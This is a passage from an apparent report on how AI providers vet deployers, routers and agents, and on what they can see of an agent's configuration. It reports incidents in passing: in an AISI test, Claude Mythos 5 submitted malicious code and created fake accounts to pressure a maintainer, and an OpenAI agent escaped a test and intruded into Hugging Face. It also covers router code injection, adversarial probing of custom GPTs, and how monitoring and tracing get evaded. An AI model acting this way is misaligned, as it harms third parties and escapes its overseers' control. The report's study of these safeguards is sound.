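Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. In it, Michael described the company as an unacceptable national security threat because it might disable or alter its model during a war. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

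#### Two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
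| Why the Department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin gave great weight to what Anthropic could and couldn't do. The government had dropped most of its argument about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, based largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. She also noted that officials were still discussing cooperation with the company on a newer model, Mythos. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026),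 a Reuters report in Defense News.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered motive irrelevant under the 2018 law, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the lack of a kill switch, the judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using old versions forever.

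The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply-chain risk. They are much harder to reconcile on why the Department acted. The refusal to sign and the public campaign to explain it happened in the same few weeks, and the two courts weighed them differently.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive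 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A win might come too late to restore the business, because by 11 September the Department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### Who should decide how a customer uses a model

The Department's case is partly about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them and said they belong to the president and the American people. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on what an army may do, and a supplier should not add to them through its terms of service.

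Commanders also need to know that a tool they plan around will work. The appeals court took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that a constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail. Michael gave two reasons for concern. He said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its prohibitions if the Department called to ask in real time. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

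The phone call illustrates how badly case-by-case approval suits some customers. An officer under missile attack can't wait two days for a reviewer, as a startup can. The other incident is weaker evidence. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to how it had used Claude in that operation, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

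Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions, but argued that it understood its own models' failures better than the Department did. It did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

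These arguments support the prohibition on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. The weapons prohibition is like a crane maker's load limit, because a customer who ignores it takes a risk that the maker understands better. The Department tests each new Claude model before using it, however, so it does not depend entirely on Anthropic's opinion. The surveillance prohibition rests more on a judgement about what the law ought to forbid. An AI company has no special expertise in that, although it can decline a sale without such expertise.

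The Department was free to buy from another vendor, as Lin pointed out, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many to choose from. It is harder to say what a customer this powerful may do to a supplier that refuses its demands. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two obvious candidates to replace Anthropic, filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacities.

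A provider that accepts "all lawful uses" keeps the right to object to illegal ones, but it would need to know what the customer was doing. The Department had a similar difficulty with its main contractors, even though it could have ordered them to answer its questions. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic because examining every possible use of Claude by each of those contractors would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

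## Where advance approval remains or has returned

OpenAI stopped reviewing ordinary applications in 2022, but it still requires advance approval for some customers and for its most dangerous models. Providers also review developers' products before listing them in their stores. These approvals differ a good deal in what applicants must submit, and few cover how an agent is configured.

### National security and law enforcement

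Since 20 November 2026, deployers have needed OpenAI's review and approval to use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes. OpenAI's October 2025 policy already required approval for the first two, but not for law enforcement. A police force that wants a model to summarise witness statements, for example, now needs approval.

OpenAI decides these requests case by case. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and it may require written terms. An approval covers only one partner, one use and one set of conditions, so the police force would have to ask again before using the model to look for suspects in phone records. The GPT-3 review similarly required a new application for each new feature.

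In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it expects to work with the United States and its allies, but that an alliance is not enough on its own. It also weighs a government's respect for human rights and the strength of its oversight, and then considers the intended use. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law. These limits resemble the two prohibitions that Anthropic refused to give up, but they leave more to interpretation. For instance, OpenAI objects to "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of a country's own population, so the limit depends heavily on who authorises the monitoring.

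OpenAI's most specific requirements concern weapons. It does not require a person to approve every action of a system that selects targets, as long as people have decided beforehand what type of target it may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints. Its reviewers should also consider how close the system comes to the use of force and whether people can manage the system effectively.

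That is a fair description of a bounded agent. The wholesaler's restocking agent, with its list of suppliers and $5,000 daily limit, is a harmless example. OpenAI therefore asks about limits on task and duration when an agent might kill someone, but its usage policy doesn't require such limits when the worst an agent might do is empty a bank account.

Checking those limits after approval is harder. OpenAI wants governments' own oversight officials to be able to see how high-risk systems are used, with audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. It accepts that its own view of highly sensitive work may be limited. In those cases, it relies on the design the government described and on the government's officials to oversee the system's use.

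OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", but it promises to share these precedents only within the company. A police force that OpenAI turns down may therefore be unable to find out whether OpenAI accepted a similar request from a nearby force.

### Routers and gateways

The other new requirement applies to model-access intermediaries, such as routers that offer many companies' models through one interface. The best-known router, OpenRouter, offers over 300 models, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the new rule from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

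OpenAI announced the approval requirement on 21 October 2026, in a post listed on its *Safety* news page as *Broad access through consistent standards*. The post named routers and AI gateways as examples of services that need approval. An application does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own features. For example, a wholesaler can use a model to restock its warehouse without approval, but a firm that sells the wholesaler's programmers access to every GPT model needs it.

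Some services fall between an application and direct access to a model. A website might let visitors chat with any of twenty models and add nothing to what they type. It has a name and a chat window, like an application, but it also gives people more or less direct access to the models, and OpenAI's policy does not define "directly". AI21 sets a minimum length for the deployer's own part of each prompt, which would be a workable test.

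Some large intermediaries may not have to apply for approval again. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says that existing agreements remain in force, including any express permissions in them. Amazon began offering OpenAI's models through Bedrock in June, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), and presumably has an agreement that permits this.

#### What an approved intermediary has to do

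OpenAI's policy does not list the documents an intermediary must submit, but the duties that follow approval are clearer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that an approved intermediary must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address any concerns and align its enforcement with that of other services. Huxiu interprets the last duty to mean that a user banned from one router should not be able to continue on another.

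A shared ban is difficult to arrange if OpenAI isn't supposed to know who the users are. If one router labels a spammer "u4471" in its safety identifiers and another labels the same person "k92", OpenAI cannot tell that the two codes refer to one person. The routers could agree to derive matching codes from, for example, the user's email address, but the spammer could avoid the match by getting a new address, which takes about a minute. A bank card or identity document would be harder to replace, but asking for one would also make a router less attractive to honest customers. According to Huxiu, OpenAI said that enforcement should be consistent and proportionate but did not explain the mechanism in detail.

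Approval also makes the router responsible for much of the vetting, since OpenAI checks the router and expects it to monitor its own customers. This is sensible because the router, unlike OpenAI, has their accounts and payment details. But the router earns money from those customers, and its reported duties don't include checking how they configure their agents.

#### The case for safety

According to Huxiu, OpenAI argues that its models have two layers of protection. The first is trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests, and works wherever the model is used. The second consists of the systems and people around the model that monitor traffic and investigate abuse. A router can weaken this second layer even if its operator doesn't intend to.

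A router's customers usually share its key, so OpenAI cannot cut off one abuser without cutting off everyone else unless the router sends safety identifiers. It is therefore reasonable for OpenAI to require these identifiers as a condition of approval, even if the router is honest.

A shared key also helps banned customers return. The toymaker FoloToy may have got around its suspension by buying from a reseller. If the reseller were approved and had a duty to investigate, the provider could at least ask it whether this had happened.

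Many resellers do not want to be vetted. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models through their own keys or credits, get around regional restrictions and do not document where they send requests. Starting from the code published with papers at two AI conferences, they found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services. Only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up the results.

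The team then tested three of the services in detail. It checked 24 endpoints, each supposedly serving a particular model from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, by comparing their answers with the "fingerprint" of the genuine model. Eleven failed the check, and another three gave answers substantially different from the official ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers.

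Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed fingerprint test does not prove that a reseller swapped the model. The three services they tested may also not be typical of the other 14. Still, *KBF* used a different method and also found mismatches among resellers, so the problem is not limited to one test.

These results support OpenAI's rule only indirectly. A reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for GPT-5 cheats its customers and damages OpenAI's reputation, but nobody has used GPT-5 to do harm. The audit also left out the businesses most likely to apply for OpenAI's approval, which are routers such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

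Routers pose a further danger to agents because they can alter what passes through them. If the model's response is an instruction to pay a supplier $600, a malicious router can change the account number before the wholesaler's orchestration code receives it. The supplier's name and the amount would still pass the wholesaler's checks, and the provider would see nothing wrong because the response it sent was correct. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study cited by Huxiu, tested 28 paid and 400 free routing services. Nine injected malicious code, and one stole cryptocurrency. Providers might catch some of this by inspecting routers before approving them, though an operator could wait until after approval to start tampering.

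#### The commercial reading

Huxiu thinks OpenAI's motives are largely commercial. The title of its article uses a Chinese phrase for offering outlaws amnesty in return for service, and the article compares routers to the bandits in the classic novel *Water Margin*, whom the imperial court pardons and then sends to fight other rebels. In Huxiu's reading, OpenAI could have tried to shut the routers down but would rather control them.

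Price is part of the argument, but it explains the new rule rather poorly. Some resellers use stolen, leaked or heavily discounted accounts and can sell access for 5% to 30% of the official price, and OpenAI loses money when its customers buy from them. But OpenAI's terms already forbid reselling keys, and a person selling stolen accounts will not apply for approval. OpenRouter might apply, but it does not undercut OpenAI, since it charges the same prices as the model companies and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add credit.

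The rule gives OpenAI new power mainly over legitimate routers. Before, it could act against a router only after the router broke a rule, or by ending the contract. Now it can refuse permission at the start or set conditions. Legitimate routers are a commercial danger to OpenAI because their customers can switch from GPT to Claude or Gemini by changing a setting. OpenAI therefore has a conflict of interest when it decides which routers to supply, whatever its reasons for wanting that power. Huxiu points out that the cost of compliance may also keep out small routers and protect large ones such as OpenRouter. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August for a reported $7.5 billion.

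Huxiu also suggests that routers are useful to OpenAI because they reach customers it cannot serve directly. This is speculative and hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that it may suspend accounts for reselling its API from unsupported countries. Huxiu's theory would be much more plausible if OpenAI approved a router that openly served those countries.

The most persuasive commercial explanation is that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from copying its models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The policy that introduced approval for routers also spelled out a ban on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them, including by writing training tasks or scoring another model's answers. Three weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting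 a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract the private reasoning its models produce before they answer. A router is a good place to hide such an attempt because it handles huge numbers of outputs for customers OpenAI can't identify.

OpenAI also defends the ban on safety grounds, arguing that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This argument is sound for a model that can break into computer networks, but much weaker for one that writes product descriptions, which the ban also covers if the model is meant as a substitute for OpenAI's.

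The safety and commercial explanations could both be true, and OpenAI's decisions about individual routers will be better evidence of its motives than its announcement. One router, b.ai, was founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun and had over two million users by July. Its users log in through a blockchain and can pay anonymously. Huxiu argues that b.ai will have to change greatly or give up GPT, because it cannot investigate people it does not know. This slightly overstates the problem, because a cryptocurrency wallet can serve as a safety identifier without revealing the user's name. But a banned user can make a new wallet in seconds, so OpenAI would have a good safety reason to refuse b.ai. It would be harder to justify on safety grounds refusing a well-run router that steered its customers towards cheaper models.

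EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy of 12 November bars use of Claude in unsupported regions. It also bars companies based there, and companies elsewhere that people or organisations in those regions control or hold a majority stake in. Anthropic can apply this eligibility rule without reviewing the customer's product. However, it may have to trace ownership through several layers of shareholders, and it cannot apply the rule to customers that a reseller hides.

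### Approval for dangerous capabilities

Some approvals depend on what the model can do. Security researchers need to find flaws in software and often have to show that an attacker could exploit them. Attackers need the same help. A classifier cannot tell from the text of a request like "write a program that exploits this flaw" whether the sender works for the bank that owns the system or wants to rob it. Knowing who the sender is therefore helps more here than it does for most applications.

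OpenAI's scheme for such work is called Daybreak, and since August 2026 it has had two tiers. Approved defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which gives them general-purpose models for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to models trained for security, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, which can help reproduce attacks and test whether they work. OpenAI confines both tiers to "explicitly authorized engagements", meaning that the system's owner has agreed to the test. Its changelog describes approval of customers but not of individual engagements, so a tester with access could presumably attack a system without its owner's consent, and OpenAI would have to detect this from the traffic.

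OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November.

Before a deployer can send requests to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires it to set up a designated project and an IP allowlist, which is a list of the network addresses that requests may come from. If a thief copies the deployer's key and uses it from another address, the request should fail. OpenAI can enforce the allowlist on its own servers, whereas for most of an agent's settings it has to rely on what the deployer reports.

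But the allowlist restricts only where requests come from. A penetration tester's agent could send every request from an approved office and still attack the wrong company. To prevent that, the tester needs a list of the systems the agent may reach and a firewall that enforces it. OpenAI could ask to see this list before approving a customer, which would take little effort from either side.

If OpenAI later detects suspicious activity above a set threshold, it may temporarily withdraw access from the deployer's whole organisation. If the deployer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may instead withdraw access only from the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This gives deployers a much stronger reason to send the identifiers than the recommendation in OpenAI's general guidance does.

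Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where legitimate and malicious users may ask for the same information. For example, a vaccine laboratory and someone planning a biological attack may both want to know what makes a virus spread more easily. Verifying the laboratory lets a provider relax safeguards that would otherwise block the laboratory's work, while keeping them in place for everyone else.

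Even a customer whose identity is not in doubt can run an agent badly. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted. Checking the institute's identity and its reasons for wanting the model would not have revealed that the agent could reach the public internet.

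A provider could approve a verified customer to use the unrestricted model only in a closed network, and require a separate request to connect it to the internet. This would sometimes inconvenience researchers, because some attacks can be studied properly only on live systems, but approved customers are few enough that someone could consider each request.

### Forms, stores and directories

The least demanding kind of advance approval is a form. In 2025, a company using Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock for the first time had to give its name and website, say who its users would be and describe what it wanted the models for. It got access as soon as it successfully submitted the form. That left no time for a careful review of the answers, so the form was closer to OpenAI's short-lived App Registration than to the GPT-3 review.

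A form like this can still be useful later, because a false answer gives the provider grounds to act. However, the form doesn't include the agent's instructions or a list of its tools. A description such as "automated stock management" would fit the wholesaler's restocking agent with or without a $5,000 cap.

Stores can ask for more because they have something to offer in return, namely a place where customers will find the product. Their reviews as of 2025, or in the GPT Store's case as it opened in January 2024, compare with Bedrock's form as follows:

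| | What the developer submits | Can the reviewer see the agent's instructions? | Can the reviewer see its tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock's form for Anthropic models | Company details, users and purpose | No | No |
| OpenAI's GPT Store | A chatbot that OpenAI hosts | Yes | Yes, as a list of connected services |
| Apps in ChatGPT | A connection to the developer's tools, with labels | No, because ChatGPT supplies the agent | Yes, as declared |
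| Anthropic's software directory | Tools with labels, and a test account | No, because Claude supplies the agent | Yes, and the reviewer can try them |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot agents | A file that defines the agent | Yes | Yes, as declared |

#### Reading the instructions

The GPT Store contains custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people have adapted by writing instructions, uploading files or connecting outside services. OpenAI hosts them, so it has their instructions, whereas GPT-3 developers had to provide only a few samples. When it opened the store, OpenAI used both automated and human review and let users report GPTs that broke the rules.

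In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) measured how well GPTs in the store complied with OpenAI's policies. They collected 782 GPTs in the romance, cybersecurity and academic categories. Their software generated prompts meant to make each GPT break a rule relevant to its category, and a language model classified the replies. On a sample, its classifications agreed closely with those of human judges. Of the GPTs tested, 58.7% showed signs of breaking the policies, and popular GPTs were no more likely to comply than obscure ones.

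The team chose categories in which violations were likely and used prompts designed to provoke them, so the figure does not mean that most of the store broke the rules. Still, OpenAI offered these GPTs in its own store after a review, and software written by a university team could find the violations without access to the GPTs' instructions.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that most of the violations came from the underlying model, not from anything the GPT's creator had added. A GPT instructed to "help students improve their essays" may write the whole essay if a student asks, because ChatGPT would. A reviewer will find nothing wrong with that instruction. Reading works better when the GPT's purpose is itself forbidden, as romantic companionship was, because creators tend to advertise the purpose. To find other violations, the reviewer has to talk to the product, as PIRG did with the bears.

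A developer who makes an agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, can define it in a file that contains its name, description, instructions and connections. In 2025, Microsoft automatically checked this file for harmful content when the developer uploaded or published the agent, and also checked users' prompts while the agent ran. The file check is quick and covers every agent, which a human reviewer could not do. But it looks for harmful content, so it can pass an agent that is told to "keep ordering until the shelves are full" and has no spending limit.

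#### Checking what the tools can do

Reviews of tools come closer to checking an agent's powers. In 2025, a developer who wanted to list an app in ChatGPT had to label whether each tool only read information, could destroy or overwrite something, or acted on systems outside the app. These labels help ChatGPT decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a developer mislabels a file-deleting tool as read-only, ChatGPT may not ask before using it. Once OpenAI had listed the app, the developer had to resubmit it to change the names or descriptions of its tools.

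Adding a tool to a listed app would therefore require another review, and OpenAI no longer had to rely on the developer to mention the change, as it did in the days of GPT-3. But the tool's code still runs on the developer's computers, so a tool called "check delivery date" could start cancelling deliveries under the same name and label, and only repeated testing would reveal the change.

Anthropic's directory of tools for Claude had similar labelling rules. Anthropic also required descriptions that matched what each tool did, and a test account with sample data so that it could try the tools. A test account is better than a two-minute video because the reviewer chooses what to test.

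The directory also excluded any tool that moved money or carried out financial transactions for users, so the wholesaler could not have listed its ordering tool there, whatever daily cap it had set. Excluding these tools let Anthropic avoid the difficulty of checking spending limits. The rule is effective for a public directory, where thousands of strangers may connect a tool without reading its description. But it does not affect the wholesaler's own agent, which calls Claude through the API and uses a tool that nobody at Anthropic has seen.

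## What a provider can see of an agent's configuration

The code for the wholesaler's ordering tool stays on the wholesaler's computers, but every request the agent sends to the provider includes a description of the tool, the agent's instructions, and much of what the agent has done so far. The provider can learn a lot from these requests about how the wholesaler meant to configure the agent, though it usually cannot tell whether anything enforces the limits in the instructions.

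### One request, part by part

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, lists the fields a request can contain. Suppose the restocking agent has just ordered its first tape of the day. Its next request might consist of:

1. The account, which the provider recognises from a secret key.
2. The system prompt: "Keep two weeks' supply of every product. Spend no more than $5,000 a day. Ask a manager before using a new supplier."
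3. Definitions of three tools, for reading the inventory, looking up prices and placing orders. The ordering tool needs a supplier, a product, a quantity and a total price.
4. The conversation so far, which includes the stock report, the model's call to order 40 cartons of tape for $600, and the reply from the wholesaler's software: "Order placed. $4,400 left today."
5. A limit on the length of the response, such as 2,000 tokens.
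6. A safety identifier, if the wholesaler chooses to send one.

The provider can read all of this configuration, but the wholesaler wrote or assembled nearly all of it. The system prompt is set for each request, not once for the agent. Even when a deployer asks OpenAI to continue an earlier conversation, the old instructions do not carry over, so the deployer can send different ones each time.

A provider also may not be able to tell from a tool's definition what the tool does. OpenAI describes a custom tool as "a function in your own code", and the request includes its name, its description and the inputs it needs, but not the code. A tool called "place_order" might charge a company card, email a supplier or add a line to a spreadsheet for someone to approve later, and its definition could be the same in each case.

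The conversation history a provider sees is the deployer's own record of events. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that the company's standard API keeps no memory between requests, so the deployer sends the whole history every time, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. Deployers may edit a history for ordinary reasons, such as to shorten a long one by summarizing it. But because the deployer supplies the history, the provider can learn from "Order placed" only what the wholesaler's software reported.

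The provider does enforce the limit on response length, but this would do little to limit the value of an order, because an order for $60,000 is barely longer than one for $600. OpenAI also lets deployers cap the number of tool calls in a response, but the cap counts only OpenAI's built-in tools, such as web search, so it would not limit the wholesaler's orders.

### What stays with the deployer

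Requests never include the orchestration code or the permissions behind each tool. The ordering tool's password might let it buy only packing materials, or it might also let it change a supplier's bank details. If the agent never tries to change those details, the provider will see no sign that it could.

Spending limits and stopping rules are usually settings in the deployer's software. The *Budget* page in the documentation for Docker's agent software gives an example in which a run stops after 50 cents, 100,000 tokens or ten minutes. Each limit is optional, and none is set by default. When one of these limits stops an agent, the provider sees only that the requests have ended, which would also happen if the agent had finished or crashed.

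The deployer also keeps the agent's stored memory. The restocking agent might have a database of notes on which suppliers deliver late. If its code copied a few lines from those notes into each request, the provider would see only those lines. The agent might also use models from several providers, in which case none of them would see the whole agent. For example, if it used Claude to choose the orders and GPT to write to suppliers, Anthropic would see the orders and OpenAI would see the letters.

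OpenAI advises deployers doing security work to block unauthorised actions, pause risky ones for human approval and keep audit logs. It treats this review of tool calls as separate from its own safeguards on the API.

### The same request without the cap

The part of the wholesaler's code that enforces the daily limit could be as short as this:

```
if price > remaining: refuse the order
place the order
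remaining = remaining - price
```

On Tuesday, a programmer tidying the code accidentally deletes the first line. The agent no longer has a cap, although the software still subtracts each order from $5,000 and reports the result. On Wednesday, the agent orders the same tape, and its next request is identical to Monday's, including the words "$4,400 left today".

The two versions behave differently only when the model tries to spend more than is left. If $300 is left and the model tries to order $700 worth of gloves, Monday's code would refuse and report the refusal, while Wednesday's code places the order and reports that −$400 is left. A provider that reads this reply can tell that something is wrong, but the wholesaler has already overspent.

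The provider may also have to wait a long time for evidence of whether code enforces the limit. The system prompt states the limit, so the model will usually stay within it either way. If the model tries to exceed the limit on 2% of days, the chance of no attempt in a 30-day month is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The provider would need to watch for about 149 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

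A provider could instead add up the prices in an account's orders each day. It would have to know which input is a price and read the replies to exclude refused orders, which also appear in the traffic. The total would show overspending but not the missing line of code.

A provider can also make the opposite mistake. A careful deployer might have its agent pay for everything with a bank card that has a $5,000 daily limit, but not mention the limit in the system prompt. The agent would then appear to the provider to have no spending limit, even though its limit is harder to break than the wholesaler's.

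The parts of an agent's configuration therefore differ in how well a provider can see them through an ordinary API:

| Part of the configuration | Provider's view | What the provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Visible | The full text, as sent with that request |
| Tool definitions | Visible | What the deployer says each tool does |
| Limit on response length | Visible | The exact figure, which the provider enforces |
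| Account | Visible | Whose key it is, though a reseller or contractor may hold it |
| Budget for using the model | Inferable from traffic | Usage that ends at the same cost every day suggests a cap |
| Budget for purchases | Inferable from traffic | Little until the agent tries to exceed it |
| Permissions behind a tool | Inferable from traffic | A successful action suggests permission, but unused permissions leave no trace |
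| Approval steps | Inferable from traffic | A pause or a note of approval suggests a person, but not how carefully the person looked |
| Stopping rules | Inferable from traffic | When the requests end, but not why |
| Stored memory | Inferable from traffic | Only what the code copies into a request |
| Orchestration code | Invisible | Nothing directly |
| Calls to other models or accounts | Invisible | Nothing, unless a request happens to mention them |

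### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

Anthropic has tried to measure how much freedom its customers give their agents. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API and had Claude judge each one from its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far.

About 80% of the calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, seemed to take an action that couldn't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

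These encouraging figures describe only what Claude could infer from the requests. The restocking agent would probably count towards the 80% on both Monday and Wednesday. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements on human involvement, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes identified one who wasn't there. They therefore treat the figure for human involvement as an upper bound on what was in the traffic. Some agents that seemed to act alone may also have had someone checking their work afterwards, outside Anthropic's view. The researchers could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

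The sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls. Software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times, made up nearly half of the sample. When the researchers grouped similar actions to rate their risk, they left out groups with too few customers, so an unusual and badly configured agent might not appear in those results.

The most important finding for vetting is that Anthropic had "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into one agent's session, so the researchers had to study each action in isolation. For example, they could have assessed a single $790 refund but could not have told whether it was one of fifty the agent had issued.

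Anthropic's researchers could learn much more from Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, because it links the requests in each session. The 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

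That increase suggests that people loosen approval settings as they come to trust an agent, so a configuration that a provider approves at launch may be out of date within months. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that they were careless.

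OpenAI can link some customer requests to earlier ones in the same conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for agents that may have misunderstood their instructions while, for example, deleting data or sending sensitive files. If a deployer uses certain OpenAI features to preserve the conversation, such as its tool for condensing long histories, OpenAI can recognise the next request as a continuation and block it. If the deployer uses the same API but manages the history itself, OpenAI can send an alert but does not stop the conversation automatically. The system does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes the system as a safeguard for Astra models.

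Whether a provider can follow an agent from one request to the next therefore depends largely on who stores the conversation. Even when OpenAI stores it, OpenAI can compare the agent's actions only with instructions it can read. It might notice an order that breaks the $5,000 rule, but it would not notice that the code enforcing the rule had been removed. The monitoring also runs while the agent works, so an action may be complete before OpenAI objects, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

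### Tracing an agent to an account

A supplier that receives three hundred orders from an agent in an hour may want the agent stopped but not know which provider's model it uses. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the account responsible. It cites an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test, but nobody identified the source until the two investigations connected.

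The method resembles the earlier suggestion of talking to a toy about a purple walrus. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. In the supplier's case, this could be a made-up reference code in an order confirmation. The investigator notes when the agent read it and asks providers to search their logs from a short period around that time. A provider that finds the code can identify the account and warn or suspend the deployer.

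In tests with deployers that were not trying to hide, the researchers recovered every code they had placed in a conversation or in a server's replies to a hacking agent. Codes placed in web pages were harder to recover, because some agents summarise a page before passing it to the model and the summary leaves out the code.

For such cases, the researchers developed a marker that survives rewording. The investigator replaces the code with several ordinary traits in the text, such as a customer's mood or a habit of speech, and the provider uses a classifier to look for that combination. When a conversation had five traits and the classifier had to find at least three, the method identified 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of others. For web pages, where the classifier had to find four of five traits, the method identified 96.9% of marked pages but wrongly matched 10.6%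 of others.

If 10,000 other conversations were active during the period, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter test, requiring six of nine traits, would reduce this to about 20, but it identified only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the matches as candidates for someone to investigate, which seems right, because a provider that suspended every match would mostly be suspending innocent deployers.

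The method was also much less reliable against deployers that knew how it worked and tried to avoid recognition. In one such test, its identification rate fell to 19.2% for marked conversations but was still 93.9% for web pages.

All the tests used artificial conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises rather than a provider's real logs. The method only works if the provider hosts the model and has kept the requests, so it cannot trace a model that the deployer runs itself and would be hard to use on an account under zero data retention. It also identifies the account without revealing anything about the configuration, so the supplier could get the orders stopped, but the provider would still have to ask the wholesaler why its cap had failed.

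### Questions for a review of agents

On its GPT-3 form, OpenAI asked about users, topics, text lengths and safeguards, questions that suited programs that produced text. It still gives deployers similar advice, such as limiting the length of inputs and outputs, having people review the output and testing the product with hostile requests. This advice is sensible for agents too, but a reviewer who relied on it could approve the restocking agent without asking how much money it can spend.

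A review of agents would need answers to questions such as these:

1. What could each tool do with the access it has, including things the deployer doesn't intend?
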